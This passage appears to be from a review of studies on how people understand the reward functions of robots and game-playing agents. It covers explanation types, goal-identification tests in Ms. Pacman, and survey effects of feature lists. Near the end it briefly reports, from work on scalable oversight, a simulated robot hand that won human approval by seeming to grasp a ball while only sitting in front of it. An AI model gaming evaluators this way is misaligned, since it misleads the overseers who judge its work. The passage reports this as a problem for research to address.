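All these participants had to infer what the agent valued, but researchers can also tell them. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations for reward functions with few or many features. Direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity. Among the other approaches, abstractions supported understanding best. These replace detailed reward information with something simpler. If the delivery robot had separate penalties for mud, gravel and wet grass, an abstraction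 might be "it avoids soft ground".

Full or nearly full information about the reward came with a higher workload, while abstractions came with a lower one when there were many features. In the 2023 thesis, Sanneman extended the comparison to situations where people had several tasks to do while reading the explanation, or where several robots shared the work. Together, the experiments suggested a trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the domain and the user. They were also made by hand, and Sanneman and colleagues describe generating them automatically as an open problem.

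Lee compared direct information with the fullest form of teaching by demonstration and got the opposite result. One group of 68 people saw the weights as a bar graph and as numbers, and the numbers stayed on screen while they predicted the robot's routes. A second group got the demonstrations and tests, and a third got both. The table shows each group's average regret (lower is better) and how well, before the final tests, they thought they understood the robot.

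| What participants received | Regret, delivery robot | Regret, skateboard robot | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 | 4.21 |
| Demonstrations and tests | 0.16 | 0.33 | 3.65 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.32 | 4.19 |

People who had only the weights did worst with both robots, and their regret with the skateboard robot was more than three times that of the other groups. They could see the weights, so their trouble must have been with planning. They also rated their understanding higher than people who had only demonstrations and tests rated theirs. One of them asked for "an example puzzle with optimal moves demonstrated".

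The studies differ in at least two ways that could explain the disagreement. Lee reports that Sanneman and Shah asked about features as well as behaviour. Someone who has just read the list of weights can answer the feature questions almost by copying, whereas Lee scored only routes. The competing explanations also differed. Sanneman and Shah's comparison included a method that summarises an agent by showing the moments when its choice matters most, while Lee's teaching method adapted to each person's mistakes. It is hard to do better than stating the weights if the aim is to get correct answers to direct probes, but such probes are therefore a poor test of whether people learned anything else from the statement.

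### What makes the questions hard

Sanneman and Shah found that more features make a reward function harder to understand and increase people's workload. Lee cites a related study of a model that predicted apartment prices. People who saw how an eight-feature version worked were worse at predicting its output than people who saw how a two-feature version worked, perhaps because eight features were too much to take in.

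The number of features is only part of the explanation, though. Both of Lee's robots had three, yet in the first study average regret was 0.18 for the delivery robot and 0.45 for the skateboard robot. The larger grid may have contributed, but Lee also points to the trade-offs. Planning around mud mostly means looking at nearby squares. With the skateboard, a person has to consider the walk to it and the ride together, then compare them with walking the whole way.

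Two routes can have nearly equal scores. Suppose the destination is 5 steps away on foot, the skateboard is 4 steps away, and the ride from there to the destination takes another 5. Fetching the skateboard scores −4 − (5 × 0.175) = −4.875, narrowly beating walking at −5. If the ride takes 7 steps, the score is −5.225 and the robot walks. Someone who thought the weight on riding was 0.78 instead of 0.825 would wrongly predict that the robot would walk in the first case. By contrast, any mud penalty between 2 and 4 gives the right route in both of the muddy scenes described earlier.

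Weights that are close together also make comparisons harder. One of the cars in the study by Septon and colleagues earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. People's success rate in judging it was 18% with random scenes, 26% with important moments, 44% with the reward bars, and 55% with the bars and important moments combined. This was one of the few cases in which the combination seemed to help, although the groups were small and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

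Features that occur together are also hard to separate. Amitai and colleagues describe an agent that valued changing lanes most and being in the right-most lane second. A car that moves into the right-most lane does both at once, so a video of it fits either order. Combining the video with the reward bars helped most in this case. The delivery robot would pose the same problem if the muddy route were always the shorter one. A person could watch it take dozens of detours without learning whether it was avoiding mud or preferring longer routes.

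People's answers depend on the quality of the explanations they see. In the Pacman study by Huber and colleagues, altered scenes were meant to show what would make the agent act differently. When the researchers tested these scenes on the three agents, those from the older method changed the agent's action as intended in only 20% to 28% of cases, compared with 46% to 59% for the researchers' own method. Participants in both groups therefore learned from many wrong examples, and the better method led to better answers. The choice of scenes also matters. When Amitai and colleagues sampled scenes at random, some revealed little about what the car valued. On those scenes, people with only the video or only the bars did worse than a coin toss, while people with both still did better.

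Adding explanations is not a reliable fix, because people need time to use them. In the war game, participants who had both bars and maps took longer at every decision than they would have if the delays from each explanation had simply added up. They also accounted for 17 of the 27 times someone ran out of time. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues concluded in the journal version of the study that the combination caused a disproportionately high cognitive load.

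People's opinions are a poor guide to which explanation is working. In the first study by Amitai and colleagues, the group that saw only the scenes had the lowest score, 31%, and the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination of video and bars last, although it had given them their best scores.

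## Can people pick the robot's goal from a list?

To score the feature comparisons, researchers had to decide which features mattered for each agent, and a participant who knew the reward function could reasonably disagree with them. Asking people to choose from a list of candidate reward functions avoids most of this problem. Researchers train a separate agent on each candidate, and the right answer is the one they used for the agent people see.

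Gyevnar and Towers proposed asking people to pick the goal from a list as a general test of explanations, and Towers and colleagues tried it on 100 people with the arcade game Ms. Pacman. Only one of their four kinds of explanation helped people much. Scores also depended on which goals were listed, sometimes as much as on people's understanding.

### Building the question

All the agents have to play the same game, so that any of them could face any situation in it. Towers and colleagues trained four agents and selected 20 screens, five for each goal. They generated an explanation from every agent for every screen, which gave them 80 questions for each kind of explanation. Each screen appeared with four different right answers, so participants could not work out the goal from the screen alone.

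The explanation must not give the answer away either, and Gyevnar and Towers point out that this rules out some useful explanations. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) has an example. The agents in this thesis predict the reward they will receive at each of the next 40 steps, and a language model turns the predictions into a sentence. When Towers told the language model what earns points in Ms. Pacman, it wrote that the agent was likely to eat dots at certain steps. Without that information, it described the same predictions as positive rewards peaking every six or seven steps, so participants would still have to infer the goal.

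Scoring participants' choices against the training reward is reliable only if the agent has learned to pursue that reward. If it hasn't, a participant who accurately describes what the agent does may still be marked wrong. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made moves that looked like mistakes to someone who knew the goal, and they suggest that longer training might help. The method also works only for an agent's overall goal. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine what an agent is trying to do over its next few moves, so a researcher who asked about that would have to label each situation by hand.

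### Four ways to play Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues gave their agents the following goals. Energy pills are the power pills of the earlier Pacman studies.

| Goal | Reward | How often it comes | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | +1 for each dot | Every 2 to 3 steps | Clear the maze and avoid ghosts |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | +1 for each energy pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps | Eat a pill, then hunt the ghosts |
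| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | Every step | Keep away from ghosts and use pills when in danger |
| Lose a Life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step | Run into a ghost, unless it is blue |

A human player might have any of the first three goals. Towers and colleagues included the fourth to see whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense from a human point of view, because people need that ability to find faults in an agent.

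Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, and rated their confidence in every answer.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Right answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | The agent's play from a similar moment in its past | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward summary | A sentence and a chart about the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
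| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | An image marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 5 |

Someone guessing at random would get 25% of the questions right on average and have about a 5% chance of getting at least three of the four right. With the saliency map, people did no better than random guessing. They did better with the two explanations that covered more than the next move.

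Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group with no explanation and suggest that a plain description of the next action could serve this purpose. Compared with the next-action sentence, the video added about 24 percentage points and the reward summary about 6.

Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right. They marked 859 of their 1,600 answers "confident" or "very confident", and 38% of those were correct. Confidence predicted accuracy best with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, although the five "very unconfident" answers did not fit this pattern. With the next-action sentence, "very confident" answers were right 21% of the time, no better than guessing.

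People's ratings of the explanations were misleading too. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of the next-action sentence at 3.50 and of the video at 3.56, although the video led to nearly twice as many right answers. The reward summary came second in accuracy but last in the ratings, at 3.01.

Some of the low scores may be due to the survey itself. Several participants wrote that the task or the explanations confused them, and Towers and colleagues wish they had checked people's attention during the survey and asked more than four questions per explanation.

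### Correcting for guessing

Guessing contributes to a score of 53%, and the shorter the list, the more it contributes. Suppose that a share q of the participants know the answer and the rest guess at random among k options. The share of right answers is then p = q + (1 − q)/k, and solving for q gives the usual correction:

q = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For the video, this is (0.53 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.37, or 37%. The reward summary drops to 13%, the next-action sentence to 5%, and the saliency map to −3%, since its score was slightly below chance. The correction helps compare lists of different lengths. If 37% of people knew the answer and the rest guessed, about 69% would answer correctly with two options, 53% with four and 45% with eight.

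The formula doesn't support the conclusion that 37% of people understood the agent's goal from the video. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-choice Tests* (1988), a teaching module on exam marking, calls the assumption behind the formula simplistic and the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer, because the corrected scores do not approximate what people would have scored without guessing.

The delivery robot's list of four goals shows how the formula can mislead when people know part of the answer. Someone who has seen only the first delivery, in which the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch, can rule out the goals of taking as few steps as possible and crossing as much mud as possible. But they cannot tell whether the robot avoids mud however many extra steps that takes or treats a patch as equivalent to three extra steps. If a group of such people guess between those two goals, they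 will get 50% right on average. The formula corrects this to 33%, as if a third of them knew the answer and the rest knew nothing, when all of them have ruled out the same two goals.

### The wrong options decide how hard the question is

In the second delivery, the robot drives through the mud to avoid four extra steps. Someone who has seen both deliveries should pick the right goal, because only the one that makes a mud patch as bad as three extra steps fits both. If the researcher instead offers goals that make a mud patch as bad as 2.5, 3 or 3.5 extra steps, all three fit both deliveries, so the same person can only guess. Their expected score drops from 100% to 33%, even though their mental model of the robot hasn't changed.

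A list can also make the right goal too easy to pick, or easy to pick for the wrong reason. Lose a Life was the only goal in Ms. Pacman with negative rewards, so people who saw the reward summary could recognise it from the minus sign alone. They identified it correctly 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals.

Someone who looked only at the sign, and guessed among the three positive goals whenever it was positive, would score 50% overall without knowing what the agent was collecting. People scored only slightly higher, 53%, with the video. With the summary they scored well below 50%, so many of them must have missed even the sign. A second goal with negative rewards would have removed this shortcut.

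With the video, people instead confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 41 people chose correctly and 46 chose energy pills and ghosts. When the goal was to lose a life, 45 people chose correctly, 28 chose energy pills and ghosts, and 21 chose survival. The agent with this goal avoids ghosts while they are blue, which may be why some people chose survival.

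Agents can behave alike even when their reward functions do not overlap. An agent rewarded for energy pills but not for dots still eats plenty of dots on its way to a pill. A researcher therefore also needs to compare the agents' behaviour and, for every pair of goals on the list, include at least one scene in which the two agents would act differently.

People also guessed some goals more often than others. With the next-action sentence, each goal was the right answer equally often, but people chose Survive 144 times, Eat Dots 111 times, Lose a Life 86 times and Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts 59 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was playing sensibly.

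This preference distorts the scores for individual goals, so each goal's score should be compared with how often people chose that goal across all questions. People recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose Survive for 36% of all questions, so they would have been right about 36% of the time on this goal even if they had ignored the explanation. Their advantage is therefore about 10 points, rather than the 21.5 points given by a comparison with 25%. The overall chance level is still 25%, because Towers and colleagues used every goal equally often. If half of the questions had been about the surviving agent, people's preference for Survive would have raised the overall score.

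The saliency maps led people to the wrong goal more consistently. For every agent, the most popular answer was wrong. For example, 37 people thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots, and no other answer got more than 25 votes. Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the parts of the screen that people think matter for a goal and the parts that influence the agent's neural network. The overall score of 22.5% looks like guessing, but the breakdown of wrong answers shows that people were misreading the maps.

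### Rating every goal instead of choosing one

Cognitive scientists have studied how people infer goals from movement, often with simple animations. In one design, participants watch a dot move through a maze with three marked destinations. The animation pauses before the dot reaches one, and participants pick the most likely destination, then rate how likely each of the other two is relative to it.

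People tend to spread their ratings while the path still fits several destinations, and they become more certain once the dot turns towards one of them. They also consider what the dot could have done. If it goes round a wall with a gap in it, they lower their rating for a destination it could have reached sooner through the gap.

A standard model of these judgements uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

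The probability that an agent has a particular goal, given what it did, is proportional to the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way, times how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

An observer of the delivery robot starts with 25% on each of the four goals. The observer assumes that the robot considers only the direct route and the detour, and that it usually takes the better one, choosing each with probability proportional to e raised to its score. If the robot counts a mud patch as three steps, the detour on the first delivery scores −6 and the direct route −7, so the robot takes the detour with probability 0.73. If it only counts steps, the detour scores −6 and the direct route −4, and the probability is 0.12. The probability is practically 1 for a robot that avoids mud however long the route, and practically 0 for one that seeks mud out. Dividing each of the four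 probabilities by their sum gives the middle column of the table, and repeating the calculation for the second delivery gives the last column.

| Goal | After the first delivery | After both deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| As few steps as possible | 6% | 18% |
| Avoid mud, however long the detour | 54% | 0% |
| A mud patch is as bad as three extra steps | 40% | 82% |
| Cross as much mud as possible | 0% | 0% |

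After the first delivery, the most likely goal is the wrong one. A careful observer who had to choose a single goal would pick "avoid mud, however long the detour" and score zero, the same as someone who was certain of that answer. Ratings distinguish the two observers, because the careful one still rates the right goal at 40%.

The Brier score, a common way of grading probability judgements, also separates the two. It adds up the squared differences between the ratings and the truth, which is 1 for the right goal and 0 for the others, so lower is better. The careful observer scores 0.66, someone who rates all four goals equally scores 0.75, and someone certain of the wrong goal scores 2.

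Ratings would also have helped to explain the Ms. Pacman results. The 46 people who mistook the dot-eating agent for one chasing energy pills and ghosts may have been nearly undecided, or they may have ruled out dots completely. The confidence question cannot distinguish these cases, because it measured how sure people were of the goal they chose, not which other goals they considered. If most of them had rated dots a close second, the video would have been a better explanation than its score suggests.

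The preference for sensible goals also looks less like a mistake given that a single move is weak evidence, so people's ratings should stay close to what they believed beforehand. Most people would expect a game-playing agent to try to stay alive. A researcher who doesn't want to measure such expectations can tell participants that all the goals are equally common.

However, ratings take longer than a single choice, and some people find probabilities difficult. Asking for the most likely goal first, as in the maze experiments, lets researchers still calculate the ordinary score.

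### Choosing the reward a robot should have

In a similar-looking task, people choose which of several reward functions would make a robot do what someone wants. The correct choice depends on that person's wishes instead of the reward used in training, and people can answer without knowing anything about the robot's current reward function.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reports a study in which 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose which of two reward functions better matched an expert's preferences. The task was a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants saw the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. The researchers counted a choice as successful if agents trained on that reward function went hungry less than agents trained on the other.

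People who saw only the reward functions chose successfully 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. The rate rose to 93% when they also saw the tau-b score described earlier, which measures how well each reward function's ranking of the trajectories matched the expert's. That score nearly gives people the answer. A chart of the two rankings raised the rate to 95%.

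The 65% result is informative about direct probes in general. These participants could read every number in the reward function, and most had taken graduate courses in the subject, but one still found it "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess what would happen.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, use explanations to choose between reward functions that the robot's training data cannot tell apart. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. Four rules fit this record equally well:

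- Stop for pedestrians.
- Stop for pedestrians with dogs.
- Stop for pedestrians or dogs.
- Stop for any object, including leaves and plastic bags.

The third is the intended rule, but a car that learned the second might not stop for a lone dog. Watching the car in the situations it has already met would not help anyone choose between the rules. Mahmud and colleagues instead propose that a human tester ask the car to explain its reward in one of those situations. The car shows how much each feature contributes. If the explanation looks wrong, the car offers another, based on a different reward function that also fits the data, and the tester picks the better of the two. The car then discards the reward functions that conflict with the tester's choice. If the explanations were random, each choice would halve the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would rule out about 99%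 of them.

In computer experiments by Mahmud and colleagues, the method's results depended heavily on the form of the explanation. For a linear reward function, a signed explanation shows the weights, while an unsigned one shows only their sizes. In the driving task, cars that learned from choices between signed explanations earned an average reward of −2.01, almost equal to the best possible −2.00. Cars that learned from unsigned explanations earned −15.6, far worse than the −4.19 they earned without any explanations. Unsigned explanations showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them, and a ranking by importance leaves out the same information.

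These results show what the method can do with a reliable tester. Mahmud and colleagues assume in their proofs that the tester always chooses correctly, and they report no trials with people. The practitioners in the grid-world study chose between reward functions without help and were wrong about a third of the time.

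## How does the list of features shape the answers?

The wrong options on a list of goals affect how many people pick the right one, and feature-ranking questions have a similar problem. To write a ranking question for the delivery robot, a researcher has to choose which features to list, how finely to divide them and what to call them. These choices make up the feature vocabulary, and different choices can produce different answers from the same people about the same robot.

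Most of the evidence on how a feature list shapes answers comes from research on opinion surveys and decision-making. People in those studies reported their own values or judged why a car wouldn't start, and none were asked about a robot. The direction of the effects probably carries over to questions about robots, but their size may not. No published study appears to have varied only the feature list while keeping the robot's behaviour the same, although the experiment would be simple to run.

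### Features people hadn't thought about

The four-feature version of the delivery robot has weights of −3 for mud, +2 for recharging, −1 for steps and −0.5 for turns. Suppose someone has watched it and noticed only that it avoids mud and favors recharging. When a researcher asks them to rank all four features, they learn from the list that the reward may include turns. They remember a route that looked oddly straight and put turns last. Their ranking is correct, but it relies partly on information they got from the question.

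Survey researchers measure this effect by splitting a sample at random and asking one half a question with a list of answers (a closed question) and the other half the same question without a list (an open question). Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, ran experiments of this kind on national samples in the United States. In a well-known example from their 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, they asked people to name the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When the list included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave an answer in that category when there was no list.

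Neither figure is obviously right. Many people who chose the option from the list probably did value independent thinking but would not have thought of it when answering in their own words. In the same way, a person who knows that the delivery robot prefers short routes may not mention steps in a written answer because they seem too obvious. An open question then underestimates what the person knows. A closed question can overestimate it, because a question about a reward function has a correct answer and the list contains much of it.

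The form of the question can also change comparisons between groups. Schuman and Presser found that the choice between open and closed questions may affect how strongly answers seem related to education. Suppose a researcher compares how well engineers and householders understand the delivery robot. If engineers are more likely to mention the battery unprompted, but both groups rank it equally well once they see it on a list, only the open question will show a gap.

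Naming a feature for people is useful when the aim is to teach the robot. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which a real robot arm asks people for demonstrations. In one condition, the arm first moves as its current reward function recommends. In another, it uses a fixed sentence to name the feature it is unsure about ("human" in one task and "laptop" in the other). The hypothesis is that the name directs people's attention to the feature that needs teaching, so they don't have to diagnose the problem themselves. A researcher who wants to know what people had already noticed has to leave such names out of the question.

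### Features missing from the list

Suppose the delivery robot also loses 2 points for each steep slope, and the researcher doesn't know this. A participant who has noticed the robot avoiding slopes can't express that in a ranking of mud, recharging, steps and turns. They may leave it out, or they may count slopes as a kind of bad ground and overstate how much mud matters.

A classic experiment suggests that people underuse an "anything else" option, the obvious remedy for an incomplete list. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012; first published in 1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some groups saw a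 diagram with three of the branches removed, so those failures belonged under "all other problems".

College students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief. A group that saw the diagram without those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but their average was 14%. They assigned most of the difference to the branches they could see. For example, they put 43% under the battery, compared with 26% in the first group, and 31% under the fuel system, compared with 19%.

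Experience reduced the error but didn't remove it. Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with experienced car mechanics, whose estimate for "all other problems" rose by only about half as much as it should have. Similarly, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully for the omitted causes.

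For the delivery robot, an empty "anything else" line is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete. A participant may also rank mud too high because slopes are missing, and the researcher will record a mistake about mud. The problem is worst when a robot has learned its reward function, because the researcher would fail to list unintended features, such as the unnecessary penalties that Anderson and colleagues' participants spotted in the war game.

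Some robot studies avoid the problem by telling people the features in advance. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted a self-driving car to show people the manoeuvres that reveal most about its priorities, such as how it balances safety against efficiency. The car chooses them using a model of how an observer learns. The model starts with a range of possible weights and updates the probability of each after every manoeuvre. It assumes that the observer already knows which features matter.

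That assumption makes the observer's task much easier. If the delivery robot goes round a patch of mud on a slope, someone who knows that the reward function counts only steps and mud can conclude that it penalizes mud. Someone who thinks slopes might matter too has three possible explanations (mud, slope or both) and needs to see how the robot handles flat mud and dry slopes to tell them apart. Huang and colleagues leave for later work the question of how a person and a robot come to agree on which features are important. A 2019 version of the study kept the assumption.

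### Splitting and merging features

A researcher could replace "mud crossed" with two features, "risk of getting stuck" and "dirt on the wheels". If the 3-point penalty for a mud patch is split into 2 points for the risk and 1 for the dirt, the robot behaves as before, but the correct ranking changes. Mud used to rank ahead of steps. Now the risk ranks first and dirt ties with steps. If the researcher split the penalty into three parts of 1 point each, every part would tie with steps.

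People tend to give an objective more weight when it is described in more detail. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports a significant effect of this kind. The study described three objectives using three, four, five or six attributes, so some people saw an objective as a single item and others saw it in several pieces. The effect appeared with several ways of asking for weights, but it was weaker with methods that had people judge whole options and worked out the weights from those judgements. An earlier fault-tree study had found a similar effect, where people judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two separate branches.

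*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people begin by giving every item in a group the same weight, then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. Suppose a participant correctly believes that, for the delivery robot, a mud patch counts three times as much as a step, and the researcher asks them to divide 100 points between the two features. The right answer is 75 for mud and 25 for steps. If people move only halfway from equal shares to the answer they believe, the participant will give 62.5 to mud and 37.5 to steps.

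| Items on the list | Equal shares | What the participant believes | Answer given | Total for mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud; steps | 50, 50 | 75, 25 | 62.5, 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Risk of getting stuck; dirt; steps | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 25, 25 | 42, 29, 29 | 71 |
| Mud; time taken; battery used | 33, 33, 33 | 75, 12.5, 12.5 | 54, 23, 23 | 54 |

In the last row, the researcher has split the cost of a step into time and battery use. The participant has the same mental model in every row, yet mud gets from 54 to 71 points. The halfway assumption is only for illustration, and real adjustments will differ, but any incomplete adjustment moves the answers in this direction. The list of features affects a ranking less than a division of points, since mud still comes first in the last row, but the ranking can change when two features have similar weights.

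Splitting a feature into kinds, unlike splitting it into aspects, leaves each part with the full weight. If the list has "wet mud" and "dry mud" instead of "mud", a patch is one or the other and still carries a 3-point penalty, so the two kinds should tie for first place. A researcher who follows the usual advice for value trees, where the parts of an objective share its weight, would wrongly expect a penalty of 1.5 for each kind.

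Merging features can hide what the researcher wants to measure. If steps and mud are combined into "difficulty of the route", a person can rank the resulting two-item list correctly without knowing whether the robot would rather take a long detour or drive through mud. This is less of a problem when the merged features have similar weights, as in the explanations by Sanneman and colleagues that group features with similar rewards.

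Lee had a related difficulty with the skateboard robot. In an early version, each step counted as only one of walking, riding or following the marked path, and all three features had negative weights. Many people struggled to work out the signs. Lee then changed the reward function so that every step subtracted a point and riding or following the path added part of it back, which made the weights on those two features positive. This seemed to help, but the evidence was anecdotal.

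The robot can behave the same way under both descriptions, although riding has a small negative weight in the early one and a large positive weight in the later one. People asked about "the weight on riding" therefore need to be told whether it includes the ordinary penalty for a step.

### What the names give away

Before seeing a delivery robot move, most people would expect it to avoid mud and look for a battery charger. With the two-feature version of the robot, someone who had never watched it could rank mud above steps, get both signs right and score full marks on either question. Lee drew the objects as abstract shapes for this reason.

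In Lee's early studies, a tutorial explained which kinds of event would change the agent's score. Participants then practised in a separate game that showed the score as they moved. In the real task, they knew that crossing a certain coloured square affected the score but had to work out from the robot's routes whether the effect was good or bad. Because the shapes were abstract, participants also couldn't use knowledge that the robot's owner would have, so their results may underestimate how well people understand a robot in a kitchen or street.

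Hiding the names can also make the task feel arbitrary. One participant, who had seen only demonstrations and tests, wrote that it would have helped a lot to know "the implication of moving into yellow or purple boxes".

Abstract shapes don't remove every expectation either. At first, Lee's robots could give up on a task for a penalty of one action if finishing it would bring a larger penalty. People had particular trouble with this option. Lee suspects they naturally tried to work out how the robot would complete the task and didn't ask whether it should. Lee removed the option in later studies.

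A researcher who has to use the features' real names can measure how much people infer from the names alone. One group ranks the features after watching the robot, and another ranks them after reading only the list. If 70% of the first group and 65% of the second rank mud first, watching the robot taught people very little about mud. It also helps to use a robot that breaks the expected pattern, such as a tracked robot that drives straight through mud. Someone who ranks mud low for that robot must have learned this from watching it, not from the word "mud".

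### Adding features that the robot doesn't use

Decoy features help researchers detect answers that come from the list. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah pair a list containing decoys with a free response so researchers can compare the results.

Without decoys, participants would do best by ticking every feature, and some people lean that way without meaning to. *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys* (2022) describes acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Suppose 70% of participants tick "turns made", which the robot uses, and 40% tick the decoy "colour of the package", which it doesn't. If people who don't know about turns tick that feature as often as people tick the decoy, the share who do know is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 50%. This is the same correction for guessing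 as before, and it needs the same caution because the two features may not be equally tempting.

Few people would think that a package's colour affects a robot's route, so participants may leave that decoy unticked even if they are suggestible. "Distance from walls" is more plausible, but if the robot's detours happen to keep it away from walls, a participant who ticks this option has noticed something real and shouldn't be marked wrong. The researcher should check that a decoy doesn't vary with a real feature in the scenes participants see. Good decoys can come from asking a small group of people to describe the robot in their own words, since other participants are likely to share their mistaken ideas.

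### When the robot's features have no names

The delivery robot's features have names because an engineer defined them. A robot that learns from camera images with a neural network may instead calculate its own features, which a person sees only as numbers. A researcher can't ask people to rank these features as they are, and Sanneman and Shah point out that explaining the reward directly may be impossible in this case.

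One proposal is to describe the reward with concepts that people understand. The researcher chooses the concepts and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the robot's reward. In 2020 work by Lage and Doshi-Velez, and by Sreedharan and colleagues, the users define the concepts themselves.

To see what such a translation does, imagine that the delivery robot has learned two features with no names, z₁ and z₂, and gives each a weight of −1. By testing the robot on many grids, an engineer discovers that z₁ equals steps plus mud patches and that z₂ equals twice the number of mud patches. The reward is then

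−z₁ − z₂ = −(steps + mud) − 2 × mud = −steps − 3 × mud

The robot gives its own two features equal importance, which in human terms means that mud matters three times as much as steps. A participant could answer only questions posed in human terms.

A robot's reward function seldom translates exactly into a given list of features. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step, 0.5 for each mud patch and 2.5 for each dark square, and every muddy square in the engineer's test grids is dark while every dry square is pale. A regression on steps and mud alone fits these grids perfectly, with weights of −1 and −3. Now suppose the robot's 4-step route crosses a dry square in the shade. Going straight scores −4 − 2.5 = −6.5 and a 6-step detour over pale, dry squares scores −6, so the robot takes the detour. The regression wrongly predicts that it will go straight, because it scores that route −4.

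The participant who ranks mud above steps answers the translated question correctly but would still be surprised by the detour. A more observant participant who thinks the robot avoids dark ground cannot say so in the ranking. The ranking shows whether people know the trade-offs among the chosen concepts in the kind of scene the engineer used for the translation, but it cannot show that the robot has anything like a concept of mud or that the list contains everything that matters.

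Before attributing a wrong answer to the participant, the researcher should therefore test the translated reward by planning routes with it in new scenes and counting how many match the robot's own. If only 80% match, a participant with a perfect ranking may make a wrong prediction because the translation is inaccurate.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) is a theoretical study of a closely related problem, that of how to infer what people want from an AI system when their feedback is based on a misjudgement of what it did. For example, people approved of a simulated robot hand's behaviour because it seemed to be grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball.

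In one model, each person has a set of features and an ontology, a function that gives how strongly each feature is present in a trajectory. The person evaluates a trajectory by adding up these strengths, weighted by how much they like each feature. A separate function describes how strongly the person believes each feature is present, given what they could see. A person may therefore agree with the robot about how important grasping is but disagree about whether it happened, and a feature-ranking question would not reveal this disagreement.

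Lang and Forré also ask when a model's features can stand in for a person's. Roughly, it is enough to have a linear translation from the model's features to the person's that is compatible with the person's beliefs about what they observe. In the example with z₁ and z₂, the translation is linear because mud is z₂/2 and steps are z₁ − z₂/2. Lang and Forré note that such translations resemble sparse autoencoders, which map the internal activity of language models to features that people can interpret. In practice, nobody has a full specification of a person's features to translate into, and a researcher's list of concepts is a guess at those features.

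In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu (2023) prefers to change the robot's features when they don't match the user's. A user may care how close a robot arm comes to them, or whether it carries a full mug of coffee "around" their laptop, and the meanings of "close" and "around" vary between people and situations. Bobu argues that listing every feature that could matter may be impossible, so people should teach the robot their features directly. The robot should also estimate how well its current features explain a person's behaviour, so that it can detect when a feature is missing.

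A user who teaches the robot a feature at least understands its name, but other people may use that name differently. If the robot has learned that "close" means within 30 centimetres and a participant thinks it means within a metre, the participant can correctly rank closeness first and still expect movements the robot won't make. Printing the definition on the list, or showing one example of each feature, would reduce this problem.

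### Asking openly first, then with a list

The argument for a fixed list is that everyone answers the same question, so researchers can compare groups and calculate scores without interpreting written answers. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, writes that closed questions came to dominate surveys because open answers are harder and more expensive to code and analyse, not because open answers had proved to be poor measures of opinion. In Geer's experiment, open answers on balance reflected the concerns that mattered to people.

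Geer's *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988) found that almost everybody answered the open questions in American political surveys. The few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer such questions in general. This is some evidence against the worry that open questions measure how well people express themselves.

A short answer may understate what a person knows. Huang and colleagues point out that people can understand a self-driving car's objective without being able to write it down, because they need only a qualitative grasp of the trade-offs. Such a person may write "it drives carefully" and score almost nothing if answers are marked on the features they name.

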